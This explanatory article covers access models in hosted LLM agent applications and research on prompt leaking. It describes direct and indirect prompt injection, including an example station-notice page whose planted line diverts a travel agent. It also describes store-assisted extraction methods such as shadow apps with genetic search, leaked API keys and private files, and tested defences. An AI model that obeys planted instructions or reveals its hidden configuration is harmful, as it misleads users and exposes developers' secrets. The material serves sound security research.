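# Black-Box Access to Third-Party LLM Agent Applications: Commercial Protection and Security

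## Who can see what in a hosted agent application

An agent application is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works through a task by calling tools such as web search and then answers the user. Many firms and individuals build these applications on a hosting platform, a company that runs them on its own servers and controls the interface. Outsiders can send a message and read the reply, but they usually cannot see the developer's instructions, the tools the agent used or the text it wrote before replying. This arrangement is called black-box access. An application's access model is the set of rules that determine which parts of it each party can see, query or change.

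The term "black box" is only clear if it specifies to whom, because the parties involved in a hosted agent application don't all see the same things. An application that shows the public only its answers may show every tool call to the firm whose website embeds it, and may send the developer's full instructions to the company that runs the model.

### The parts of an application

In a hypothetical example, a two-person firm builds a travel planner on an agent platform, and a larger firm's booking site sends its customers' questions to the planner.

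At the centre sits a model, which the two-person firm did not train. It picks one from the platform's menu and adds a configuration, meaning everything the app developer supplies. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *The Next Frontier of LLM Applications*, list the usual choices: a persona and prompt, input and output formats, how varied the replies should be, knowledge bases, plugins, workflows. For the planner these come to:

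- A system prompt, which is hidden text that the platform places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. The planner's runs to two pages. Prefer trains to flights for journeys under five hours, never offer a change shorter than twelve minutes, stay off the subject of visas.
- Tools, which are functions the model can ask the platform to run. The planner has a timetable search, a route lookup at a commercial map service, and a page reader for local notices about strikes and broken lifts. Each has a definition giving its name, its purpose and the fields it expects.
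- A knowledge file. The firm spent a winter timing the walk between platforms at 300 stations and put the results in a spreadsheet. The platform searches it and pastes the relevant rows into the model's input.
- A skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and files, that an agent loads for one kind of task. The planner has one for wheelchair users.
- A workflow that fixes the order of work: read the request, search timetables, check the changes against the spreadsheet, write the reply.

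Not every application has all of this. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares six hosting platforms. Two, OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, mainly host applications defined almost entirely by their system prompts. The other four, from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, let developers add tools and workflows. The system prompt is central on all six, and the paper compares it to the program logic of ordinary software, with the model as the engine that executes it. By that analogy, the two-page prompt is the planner's source code and the spreadsheet is its data.

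Developers can publish an agent application in a few clicks. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent integration and publishing* describes the common ways to do so: a chat page at its own address, the same page embedded as a window in an existing website, or an API that other software calls directly. Developers can also list an application in a store. Hosting appeals to businesses because someone else runs the infrastructure. *LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an IKEA assistant in the GPT Store, for which the retailer supplies product knowledge but doesn't have to run a model.

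### The parties

The model provider trains the model and usually runs it. The hosting platform runs the application. The app developer (here the two-person firm) builds and publishes the application, and an integrating developer (the booking site) builds on someone else's hosted application or model through its interface. The user wants to travel somewhere. An outside tester is a researcher, auditor or customer's security team that examines the application but doesn't belong to any of the firms behind it. An attacker wants something the access model is supposed to deny.

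One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both model provider and hosting platform for the GPT Store. The host and model provider can also be unrelated. Anyone who installs the open-source edition of Coze, ByteDance's agent-building platform, has to connect a model service before building anything, according to its setup notes.

Researchers usually model the attacker as a malicious user. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who has only the public interface, knows neither the system prompt nor the model's internals, and can ask unlimited questions. This is a reasonable minimum for an attacker's access, but an attacker can also sign up as an integrating developer, and on some platforms developers can see much more.

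### Levels of access

A customer of the booking site types a question: how do I get from Lyon to Ghent on Friday, arriving before six?

The site's server sends that sentence to the platform along with an access token, a string that works like a password for software. The platform adds the system prompt before the sentence and passes both to the model. The model generates a call to the timetable search tool. The platform runs the search and returns the results, with some rows from the spreadsheet. After a few such rounds, the model writes out a route, and the booking site displays it. The record of tool calls, tool results and intermediate files is the execution trace. The model may also write reasoning text before the visible answer, for example weighing an earlier train against a tight change in Lille. This text is the reasoning trace.

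Three terms describe how much of this a party gets:

- Black-box access means being able to send inputs and read outputs, with no view of anything in between.
- Grey-box access is black-box access plus some internal record, such as the list of tool calls.
- White-box access means being able to read the internals themselves. For an application that is the configuration and the full execution trace. People who study models generally mean the weights as well, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour.

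The last term causes trouble because one of its two senses can apply without the other. The two-person firm, for example, can read its entire configuration but will probably never see the model's weights.

The table shows who normally sees what. Individual platforms differ, and the cells with conditions in them are where most of the differences lie.

| Party | Configuration | Input | Final output | Tool calls and results | Reasoning trace | Model weights |
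|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (running the model) | The parts that enter the model's input | Yes | Yes | The parts that pass through the model | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model provider returns it | If it runs the model itself |
| App developer | Yes | Own tests; others' if the platform shares logs | Same as for input | Same as for input | If platform and provider return it | No |
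| Integrating developer | Public description only | What its own customers send | Yes | Often, through the API | Sometimes | No |
| User | Public description only | Own | Own | Rarely in full | Rarely in full | No |
| Outside tester | By agreement only | Own tests | Own tests | By agreement, or through the API | By agreement, or through the API | Rarely |
| Attacker | Public description only | Own | Own | If the attacker gets API access | If the attacker gets API access | No |

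In the Lyon example, the customer sees the question and the route. The booking site sees both, and may also see that the planner searched timetables for a particular pair of cities and date. The two-person firm knows the system prompt but may never learn that anyone asked about Ghent. The platform sees everything that passes through its servers. A separate model provider receives the system prompt, the question and the search results as one long text, but may not know that the booking site exists. The map service, an eighth party, receives a start point, an end point and a key that identifies the account to bill.

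The weights column has an exception because some developers build on open-weight models, which anyone can download. An attacker who works out which model an application uses can then study its weights. Yang and colleagues treat access to the weights as normal for a platform operator. That fits the large companies in their study, several of which train their own models, better than it fits a small host that rents a model from someone else.

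### What Coze returns to a caller

Coze's *6. API Reference*, written for the open-source edition, describes what a caller can see once a developer publishes an agent as an API service. The chat call returns a stream of messages, including the passages the agent retrieved from its knowledge base, each tool call with the tool's name and arguments, the tool's output, and the answer. The stream ends with a count of the tokens used (the word fragments by which providers bill).

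That is grey-box access, and it reveals a lot. If the two-person firm had built the planner on Coze, the booking site would receive, without any trick, the relevant rows of the walking-time spreadsheet with each answer that drew on them. Over a year of ordinary customer questions, the site could collect a fair part of the winter's work.

What the booking site can see also depends on which API call it makes. The call that lists a conversation's messages leaves out tool calls and results, while the call that fetches the details of one chat includes them. A caller can list only the conversations it created, so the app developer does not automatically see the booking site's traffic this way. If someone runs a workflow directly, the reply includes a link to a debugging page that shows every step's inputs and outputs. Anyone who can open the link can see most of how the workflow operates. If a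 workflow depends on an agent, Coze requires a token with permission for that agent's workspace, so the debugging page seems meant more for the developer's own staff than for customers.

The reply formats have no field for the system prompt. Callers may still see some configuration, because Coze says API users can view an agent's "basic settings", though it doesn't specify there which settings it means. The open-source edition returns reasoning text only with one model, DeepSeek-R1. Coze's software kit for the hosted service defines the same kinds of tool messages and returns reasoning only when the model supports it and the agent has "deep thinking" switched on. The app developer's choice of that setting therefore partly determines how much of the agent's workings callers can see.

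Dify, another platform for building agents, is similar to Coze in this respect. It sends API callers an event for each step an agent takes, with fields for the thought, the tool, and the tool's input and output.

Coze's API gives a caller more than a person sees on a chat page, at least for tool calls and recalled passages. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies applications in which several model-driven agents pass work to one another. It states that commercial developers typically expose only the first agent's input and the last agent's output, and it names Coze as a platform that hosts valuable applications. That description is probably right for the chat page, but an attacker who obtains an API token may start from a better position than the paper assumes.

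Embedding an agent in a web page can give users the integrating developer's access. A guide from HKMU, a university in Hong Kong, tells site owners to paste their Coze access token into the page's code, which visitors can normally read in their browser. The platform treats anyone who presents the token as the integrating developer, within the token's permissions.

### Agents that call other agents

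The caller can also be another agent. The booking firm might run its own agent and let it delegate routes to the planner. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard for this kind of delegation. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026.

Under its "Opaque Execution" principle, the A2A protocol lets agents collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The principle permits this opacity but doesn't require it, so a developer can still pass along the execution trace.

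In *A2A v1.0*, a guide published by the foundation that now hosts the A2A protocol, Ghumare (2026) tells builders to assume they will not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The caller gets an "agent card", a task number, the states the task passes through (working, waiting for input, completed and so on) and the finished result. In Ghumare's example, one company's agent asks another's for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport. The protocol does not cover what the second agent does inside its own process.

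The agent card is visible to anyone who might call the agent. It gives the agent's identity, abilities, address and login method. *Skill-as-API* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) objects that this already gives information away. A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, both publish a name, a description and the expected inputs and outputs for every ability on offer. Neither lets an owner hide that an ability exists, and both leave it to each application to keep its system prompt secret. Zhao and colleagues are proposing their own protocol and have reason to stress the gap, but the exposure of abilities does follow from the card's purpose, which is to help callers find the agent.

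So what the booking firm sees would depend on how it reaches the planner. Through an API like Coze's, it would see tool calls and spreadsheet rows, while through A2A it would by default see a card, some status updates and a route.

### Why developers hide the inside

The most commonly cited reason for hiding an application's configuration is to prevent copying. Wang and colleagues argue that a good multi-agent application takes considerable time and computation to design, but that anyone with the leaked configuration can replicate it at minimal cost. The same applies to the planner. Any competitor can rent the model it uses, so they would need only its two pages of instructions and its spreadsheet to copy it.

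Stores let developers earn money from the applications they publish, so someone who copies an application's configuration can resell it under another name. The original developer then competes with a copy of its own work, sold at a lower price because the copier has no development costs to recover.

Some configurations also contain safety rules. A few of the system prompts that Yang and colleagues obtained contained instructions for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions. An attacker who can read the refusal conditions can write requests that avoid triggering them. Other prompts contain secrets. In the same study, a popular travel-planning application, a real counterpart to the invented planner, had the developer's key for Amap, a Chinese map service, in its system prompt. Anyone who obtained the key could run up usage on the developer's account.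 Storing the key elsewhere would be better than relying on a hidden prompt, but as long as the key is in the prompt, the developer has another reason to hide it.

Simplicity is another reason for opacity, separate from secrecy. The customer wants a route, not forty lines of timetable data. The booking site's programmers want an interface that stays the same when the planner's developer swaps one timetable tool for another. A2A's designers had a similar aim, since they wanted agents built by different companies with different software to work together with little information about each other. The project's summary of A2A adds security and intellectual property as reasons for opacity, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes opacity as a privacy benefit.

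The reasons for hiding parts of an agent application serve different people. Secrecy against copying serves the app developer, a hidden safety rule is meant to serve the platform and the public, and a simple interface serves whoever connects to it. These reasons also call for hiding different things. The booking site can inspect a tool call without learning the jailbreak rules, and a developer who cares only about a stable interface loses nothing if a tester reads the system prompt.

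### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's message and the contents of a web page as text in a single input. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text, and most attacks on hosted agents exploit this.

In direct prompt injection, the user writes instructions meant to override the developer's. A customer might use the booking site's chat window to get the planner to drop its travel rules and do something else. Prompt leaking, which gets an application to reveal its hidden system prompt through its ordinary interface, usually works this way. It succeeded on more than 80% of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested.

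In indirect prompt injection, the attacker diverts the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose someone adds a line to a page of station notices telling any AI system that reads it to send travellers by way of a particular hotel. When the customer asks about Ghent, the planner's page reader fetches the notices, and the planner returns a route with an odd overnight stop. Zhao and colleagues take the direct and indirect categories from the software-security organisation OWASP, and also consider tool results and stored conversation history as attack channels.

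Direct injection requires the ability to send input, which every user has. An indirect attacker only has to put text where the agent will look. This attacker doesn't need an account with the planner, the platform or the booking site, and may never see any of the agent's output.

The parties also have different evidence for detecting the planted line. The customer sees only the strange route. The booking site could find the line if its API connection returns tool results and somebody reads them. The two-person firm could fix the planner, but it can look for the line only if the platform shares the execution trace of a conversation that took place on another company's website.

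## Hidden configurations in six app stores

Soon after the GPT Store opened in January 2024, researchers began checking whether its applications' configurations stayed hidden. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) reports on ten months of monitoring three stores that list GPTs, the applications people build on ChatGPT. The study included weekly attempts to extract the GPTs' system prompts, knowledge files and API details. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) cites it as finding that nearly 90% of system prompts could be extracted.

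That evidence came from one company's platform. In 2026, two teams each attacked applications in six stores, each owned by a different company, and both obtained the system prompts of most of the applications they tried. Their reported success rates differ, mainly because they used different attacks and accepted different evidence of success.

### Counting leaks without the original

Yang and colleagues selected 200 applications from each of six hosting platforms, based on popularity, range of functions and coverage of the platform's categories. They took their attack queries from collections that security enthusiasts had already published. An automated pipeline sent each query to each application ten times through the ordinary interface and logged the replies. The method required no knowledge of the target, so the results are close to what a patient outsider could get.

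It was hard to confirm that a reply contained the real system prompt, because a language model asked for its instructions can invent plausible ones and the researchers had no originals for comparison. Where a developer had left contact details, they asked whether the text was the system prompt. Otherwise, they compared the ten replies to the same query. If at least seven agreed in meaning, the case became a candidate, and it counted as a leak only if two researchers who read the logs separately both judged it to be one.

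The reasoning is that invented text tends to change from one run to the next, while a model that copies from its input produces much the same text each time. The rule is sensible, but it can miss real leaks and accept fake ones. An application that releases its prompt in three replies out of ten counts as safe, although those three replies might be all someone needs to copy it. Some developers also plant a fake prompt for the model to reveal when asked, and this decoy can pass because it recurs as reliably as the real prompt would. Two careful readers would probably catch a one-line decoy, but they would have more trouble with a well-written one.

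Yang and colleagues don't report how many of their cases were confirmed by a developer, so it is hard to tell how much their results depend on the seven-in-ten rule. They also withhold the prompts they obtained and delete them after notifying the developers and platforms. This is right for the developers, but it means outsiders can't recheck the judgements.

By this count, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked. The platform with the fewest leaking applications had 162 out of 200 (81%), and the platform with the most had 187 (93.5%).

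The paper names the six platforms but, for ethical reasons, reports their results under the letters A to F. Developers therefore cannot use the results to tell whether Coze or Poe is safer. Readers also cannot compare the four platforms that support tools and workflows with the two that mostly host prompts, or match a platform's rate to the fixes its owner later made.

With 200 applications per platform, chance can shift a rate near 90% by about four points either way, so the differences among the four platforms between 89% and 93.5% are too small to rank them. Platform D, at 81%, looks different from the top of the range. It may have better filters, a more resistant model or more cautious developers. Because Platform D is not named, other platforms can't find out which of these explains its lower rate and copy it.

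### How the store helps an attacker

*LLMThief*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, treats the store, more than the model, as the weak point. The figures here come from the slides the team prepared for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. The six stores belong to five of the same companies plus FlowGPT, a smaller prompt-sharing site that replaces Tencent. One team member is affiliated with Baidu, which owns one of the six stores.

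Their first point is that a model is less likely to refuse a request that already contains some true detail of the hidden configuration. By their account, the blunt requests that worked on ChatGPT, Copilot and Edge in 2023 and 2024 no longer work well on advanced models. A true detail helps because a language model works by continuing the text it is given, and the detail gives it something to continue from. An attacker who knows a little about a configuration can therefore often get the rest.

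Stores reveal these details through their normal operation. Chen and colleagues reviewed the stores' documentation, settings and functions and found eight features that helped expose this information. Some disclosed the standard wording that a store puts at the start of its applications' prompts. Others disclosed the address of an external service that an application calls, or let users download a knowledge file. A product team might not consider the standard wording sensitive, since it is the same for every application in the store.

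Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high leakage rate they found in the GPT Store. They blame weak protection of the prompts and the uniformity of developers' instructions, which OpenAI's builder tool writes in a fixed format with a fixed opening.

A store may defend its applications by screening incoming messages, relying on the model's safety training, and screening outgoing replies, on top of whatever the developer wrote into the prompt. Outsiders can't see these layers, but they can test them, because anyone can publish an application and a store's defences are consistent across its applications. An attacker can publish an application with a prompt of their own, attack it, and compare the reply with that prompt. An attack that works there will probably work on the store's other applications. Chen and colleagues call these test applications "shadow" apps. They automate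 the search for attacks with a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps the variations that score best, recombines them and tries again.

This attacker has signed up as an app developer, which gives them a full view of one configuration and black-box access to all the others. Because the defences are shared, what the attacker learns from the first configuration also applies to the rest. Yang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, but developer accounts are easy to get, so the stronger assumption seems fairer for these stores.

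Developers still have good reason to share a filter, because one repair protects every application at once, and a two-person firm such as the one behind the travel planner is unlikely to build a better one. The arrangement is weaker where it relies on outsiders not knowing how the filter behaves, since any of them can pay to run an application behind it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 300 applications of their own across the six stores. They recovered nearly 100% of the system prompts in four stores, and accurate names and parameters of external APIs in two. No store completely prevented leakage of private content from knowledge files. The method did better overall than five earlier methods. They then tested it on 4,164 real applications and obtained 4,099 system prompts and 481 API parameters. If each prompt came from a different application, the method obtained prompts from 98%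 of them.

### Why the rates differ

Wu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tried a simple attack and then more elaborate ones on the same set of applications. They tested the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the GPT Store (96 in all, judging by their percentages), when GPTs ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5. One basic request produced the system prompt for 77 of them (80.2%). They then tried twelve methods that were more elaborate on the remaining 19. Several well-known jailbreaks from earlier years failed every time, but the most effective method, which relies on a very long input, worked on 16.

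A study that stopped after the first request would have reported that a fifth of the top GPTs kept their prompts secret. Further attempts on the same GPTs reduce that figure to 3% or less.

| Study | Applications | Attack | Evidence that the prompt was genuine | Prompts obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, first round | 96 top-ranked GPTs | One basic request | Consistent replies over several trials; later check on rebuilt GPTs | 80% |
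| Wu and colleagues, second round | The 19 that resisted | Twelve further methods | Same | 16 of 19 with the best method |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 on six platforms | Published queries, ten tries each | Developer's confirmation, or seven similar replies in ten plus two reviewers | 89% |
| Chen and colleagues, own applications | 300 in six stores | Clues from the store plus automated search | Comparison with the known original | Nearly 100% in four stores |
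| Chen and colleagues, real applications | 4,164 in six stores | Same | No rule given in the slides | 98% |

Attackers' effort seems to explain most of the spread between 80% and 98%. The one-request attack did worst, the published queries did better, and the attacks adapted to the target did best. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it directly, and the studies differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues' seven-in-ten rule lowers their figure by excluding occasional leaks. Wu and colleagues looked only at the most popular GPTs, whose developers have the most to protect. The sets of stores overlap only partly, and platforms change their models and filters from month to month.

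*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) also sorts GPTs by whether their defences are primitive, adequate or fortified, and uses a separate attack phase for each group. A developer could learn more from a separate attack success rate for each group than from a single average, which mostly reflects how many developers made no serious attempt to hide anything.

Chen and colleagues' 300 test applications provide the strongest evidence, because the researchers had the originals and could check each reply against them. However, applications written for a test may be simpler than real ones, or lack their odd home-made defences. For the 4,164 real applications, the slides give no rule for deciding that a prompt was genuine. The results from the test applications make those from the real ones somewhat more credible, particularly in the four stores where the method almost never failed.

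A 98% rate across all six stores is higher than one would expect if the method worked nearly every time in only four of them. Perhaps most of the real applications came from those four stores, or the ones in the other two had weaker protection than the test applications did.

To check their extractions, Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the GPTs from the extracted information, attacked the copies in the same way, and found that the output matched what they had put in. This is good evidence that the attack returns a prompt accurately when a GPT has one. It can't show that the first extraction was complete, because if that extraction had missed a paragraph, the copy would lack it too and the comparison would still match.

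### What the leaked text contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the prompts they had confirmed:

- All of them contained the application's working logic, meaning its task and its rules, in enough detail to reconstruct or clone it. This is close to true by definition, since a system prompt exists to hold those things.
- 5.1% contained workflow information, such as the names of workflows, the way the application calls its tools, and the inputs and outputs involved.
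- 4.7% contained material from the knowledge base, including private documents.
- 2.9% gave away the developer's own details. Some had home addresses in them.
- 1.6%, or about 17 applications, contained access secrets such as API keys and private API addresses. The travel application with the Amap key belongs here.
- 0.8% contained internal rules for defending the underlying model against jailbreaks and injection, mostly on platform A.

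The last group is small, but leaking it may not harm the developer. Yang and colleagues describe these as proprietary rules for the model itself, and they seem more likely to belong to the platform or the model provider. If so, an outsider can learn something about the host's security by questioning a third-party application.

The low percentages for workflows and knowledge files are weak evidence that either is safe. Yang and colleagues asked applications for their prompts and noted what else was in them, so 4.7% is the share of prompts that contained file content. It does not measure how often a direct attempt to extract the files would succeed.

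Wu and colleagues asked GPTs for the details of three built-in tools, 40 custom tools (connections to outside services that the developer had added) and 24 knowledge files, and succeeded every time. The 40 custom tools are a fairly solid sample, because about a third of the top GPTs had at least one. The evidence on knowledge files is more limited, because all 24 came from just five GPTs, and 17 came from one of these, Grimoire. The researchers partly acknowledge this by listing the small sample among the study's weaknesses.

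They also found that GPTs store a user's uploads in the same folder as the developer's knowledge files. If the two-person firm had published its travel planner as a GPT, the spreadsheet of walking times would be in the same folder as any timetable or screenshot a customer uploaded. The researchers don't think developers or users can reliably separate the two by managing their files, because neither can change where the platform stores them.

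The same requests also succeeded every time when they reached the GPTs through another program that ChatGPT's desktop application could read. But the researchers had told the GPT to carry out whatever it found in that program, so this was a weaker test than text planted by a stranger would be. The result still suggests that filtering only the chat box would not be enough.

Chen and colleagues found similar material in real applications. Some of the 481 API parameters belonged to functions that fetch web pages or call outside services, from which an attacker can learn where a misdirected application might do damage. Other parameters, such as request identifiers, give an attacker a starting point for probing the service behind the application. Some prompts contained email addresses, phone numbers and API keys, and the slides cite a video tutorial that recommends putting the key in the prompt.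 One knowledge file held confidential data from a bank.

Chen and colleagues show prompts on sale for $5.99 and $6.99. Each one sells for little, but an automated attack can collect thousands of them.

Leaked details can also enable other attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, a coding agent, where an attacker could use details from the leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected page-reading tool and extract configuration files. Wu and colleagues tested tool misuse separately, by trying to make GPTs draw a violent scene, list the files on the system they ran on, or summarise adult material. A plain request worked about 40% of the time on average. The same request inside an uploaded document worked 95% of the time, again with the GPT instructed to follow the document. They suspect that the platform's defences screen what a user types more strictly than what comes from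 a tool or a file.

### Prompts that forbid disclosure

About 52% of the applications that leaked in Yang and colleagues' study had a prompt that included an instruction not to reveal it, and some described the prompt as confidential. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection.

Defensive instructions failed in at least 80% of the applications that had them. Of the 1,064 applications that leaked, 52%, or about 553, had such an instruction. Nobody has read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak, so we don't know how many of those had one. If all 136 did, 689 applications had a defensive instruction and 553 of them, or 80%, leaked anyway. If some of the 136 had none, the failure rate is higher.

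Wu and colleagues report a much better result. They wrote a longer protective text that stresses the prompt's importance, lists common attacks and supplies a stock reply, and added it to their rebuilt GPTs. The highest success rate of any attack on the prompt fell from 96.3% to zero. For custom tools and files, success fell from 100% to 7.4% when the request came through the chat and to 22.2% when it came through another program.

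The protective text may well be worded better than what most developers write, but it also faced an easier test. The researchers wrote it with their list of attacks in front of them, then tested it against the same list. They didn't try an attack designed to get around it, and they left its effect on ordinary use for later work. They present it as a low-effort mitigation, which seems about right. Yang and colleagues later compared seven existing defences on their own benchmark, LeakBench, with usefulness as one of the measures.

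The stock reply is a decoy that makes leaks harder to measure. To an outsider, an application that returns it ten times out of ten looks much like one that has leaked a short prompt.

### What the vendors did

Both 2026 teams reported their findings to the companies before or alongside publication. All six companies in each study acknowledged the problem, but they disagreed about what kind of problem it is.

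| Company | Response to Yang and colleagues | Response to Chen and colleagues | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Medium-severity vulnerability, bounty acknowledgement | Confirmed, with a reward | None |
| Baidu | Medium-severity vulnerability, bounty acknowledgement | Confirmed, with a reward | None |
| ByteDance (Coze) | Acknowledged, no severity rating | Confirmed, with a reward | A leakage-prevention feature |
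| OpenAI | Acknowledged, no severity rating | Confirmed | Security warnings for GPTs |
| Quora (Poe) | Acknowledged, no severity rating | Confirmed | None |
| Tencent | Acknowledged, no severity rating | Not in the study | None |
| FlowGPT | Not in the study | Confirmed | Removed the exposed opening phrase |

Yang and colleagues explain the missing ratings by quoting OpenAI's public bug-bounty policy, which describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The policy is a general rule, not a reply to their report, but it describes language models fairly because no patch makes a model reliably withhold a secret in its input.

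Some of the problems Chen and colleagues found, however, are discrete bugs. FlowGPT publicly displayed a phrase that helped attackers, then stopped displaying it. A download link for a knowledge file is an ordinary access-control mistake that web developers have been fixing for decades. Companies that attribute every leak to model behaviour may overlook fixes that don't involve the model.

The other two changes are harder to assess. OpenAI's warnings may lead developers to put less in their GPTs, but they don't protect the prompts already there. Coze's leakage-prevention feature seems more substantial, but Chen and colleagues list it without giving a date or reporting a test. Yang and colleagues' results don't show whether it works either, because they identify Coze and the other five platforms only by letter and don't say whether the feature was on. When they wrote their paper, they were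 still waiting to hear from the platforms about fixes. Wu and colleagues' ethics section doesn't mention a report to OpenAI.

Yang and colleagues also wrote to 368 individual developers. Many who replied were surprised that users could get at the prompt, since they had assumed the platform kept it private. Some removed personal information from their prompts. The developer of the travel application cancelled the exposed Amap key, so that key is no longer a risk even if the prompt leaks again.

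Chen and colleagues advise developers never to upload private data to an LLM app store. This is fairly easy with an API key, which can be stored elsewhere, but harder with the travel planner's spreadsheet of walking times, because the planner needs it to do the one thing that sets it apart from its competitors.

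## A test of defences for hidden system prompts

A developer who can't remove the valuable part of a configuration depends on the platform to stop the model from reciting it. In the second half of their study, Yang and colleagues tested seven published defences against the same attacks on the same prompts. They ran the models themselves, so they had the original prompts and could check each reply against them. Each defence leaked heavily, made the application's ordinary answers worse, or did both, so the team built an eighth.

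### The benchmark

The team built a benchmark for the trial, LeakBench, which uses 50 system prompts from public collections such as Awesome ChatGPT Prompts. It has 200 attacks per model, from three sources: queries that security enthusiasts share online, hand-written attacks from earlier papers, and queries from PLeak, a program that automatically searches for wording that makes models reveal their prompts. It also has about 100 harmless questions per prompt, about 5,000 in all, to test whether the application still does its job.

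The test uses Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All three are small and far weaker than the best models of 2026, but anyone can download their weights, and several of the defences require access to the weights.

Each defence gets four scores. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compares the reply to each attack with the original prompt and scores the leakage from 1 (nothing like it) to 10 (word for word). To catch paraphrases, a separate program measures how close the two texts are in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. GPT-4.1 also grades the replies to harmless questions from 1 to 10, once for how useful they are and how well they follow the system prompt, and once for how closely they match the undefended application's replies.

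Three of the four scores therefore depend on one model's judgement. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that similarity to the original doesn't measure how valuable a leak is to an attacker. A reply that revealed only the travel planner's twelve-minute rule would score low, even if that rule was all a competitor wanted.

### Seven existing defences

Four of the defences add text to the system prompt. One scatters rare or irrelevant words around it to disrupt attacks that rely on matching its meaning. Another puts a long run of meaningless repetition before it. A third adds a decoy for the attacker to find, and the last tells the model never to quote more than a set number of words. A developer can add any of these in the platform's text box.

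PromptKeeper works on the reply instead. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, describe a check that runs after the model has written its answer and before the user sees it:

1. The model writes a reply using the real system prompt.
2. The system averages the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the words of that reply, which it gets as a by-product of writing it.
3. It compares the average with two reference sets prepared in advance, one of replies written with the system prompt and one of replies written without it.
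4. If the reply doesn't look enough like the second set, the system discards it and has the model answer again from a dummy prompt, a generic text of about the same length.

Jiang and colleagues chose a second answer over a refusal because an attacker who gets the model to repeat a guess at the prompt can learn from a refusal that the guess was close.

PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the readable prompt. A model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a long list of numbers). A soft prompt is a block of such vectors that is learned in training and doesn't have to match any real words. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), David Pape and colleagues train a soft prompt until the model gives the same outputs on a set of sample questions as it did with the original text. An attacker who extracts the soft prompt gets nothing readable. System Vectors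 (SysVec), by Bochuan Cao and colleagues, also uses learned vectors, but adds them to the calculations in the model's middle layers.

The table gives the leakage score, where lower is better, and the usefulness score, where higher is better. PromptObfuscation has no Mistral result because that model lacks the stable markers the method needs to insert a soft prompt.

| Defence | Leakage: Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral | Usefulness: Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
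|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 5.37 | 6.02 | 5.40 | 7.24 | 7.13 | 6.00 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.66 | 5.63 | 5.67 | 7.40 | 7.42 | 6.26 |
| Decoy prompt | 5.51 | 6.20 | 5.25 | 7.11 | 7.21 | 6.30 |
| Limit on quotation | 6.08 | 7.09 | 6.39 | 7.63 | 7.59 | 7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 5.85 | 2.53 | 3.99 | 5.57 | 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 1.12 | – | 4.34 | 5.34 | – |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 4.13 |

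The added text does little harm to ordinary use, but it doesn't stop much leakage. The main results don't include an undefended application. In a later test with different attack queries, undefended Llama-3.1 scored between 6.09 and 7.54 for leakage, not far above the scores with the four text defences. Of the seven defences, the limit on quotation was the most useful on every model, but it also leaked the most. Yang and colleagues think these defences were designed for older, less subtle attacks.

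On two models, PromptKeeper's leakage score was less than half that of the text defences. On Llama-3.1 it did slightly worse than the repeated prefix, and it made replies much less useful on every model. Yang and colleagues explain that harmless replies vary more than the test allows for, so it wrongly flags many of them. The reference sets may add to the problem. The set representing leaks consists of ordinary replies written with the system prompt, so a reply that follows the prompt closely can look like a leak. An innocent customer would then get an answer written with the dummy prompt, which doesn't include the planner's preference for trains. The tolerance is adjustable, but this trial used only the default.

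PromptObfuscation and SysVec came close to the minimum leakage score of 1, but their usefulness was poor. A finite set of sample questions can't cover everything a system prompt does. If no sample involves a five-hour journey, the planner's rule about such journeys may be lost in the conversion. The trial may also understate what PromptObfuscation can do. Yang and colleagues trained it on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions unrelated to the applications, because Pape and colleagues had done so in their case study. Training it on questions typical of each application might preserve more of that application's behaviour.

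Some trade-off is unavoidable. Jiang and colleagues point out that a prompt is perfectly private only if the model never receives it, in which case the prompt has no effect.

Defences built for other attacks don't necessarily stop prompt leaking. DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, flagged only 38.3% of LeakBench's attack queries. It looks for commands that hijack the model's task, and many prompt-leaking requests contain no such commands.

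### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues then asked why an instruction to keep the prompt secret fails so often, as it had in hundreds of the live applications they attacked. They explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of its input.

A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. Before writing each one, it scores every earlier token by how well that token matches what the model is about to write. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to what comes next.

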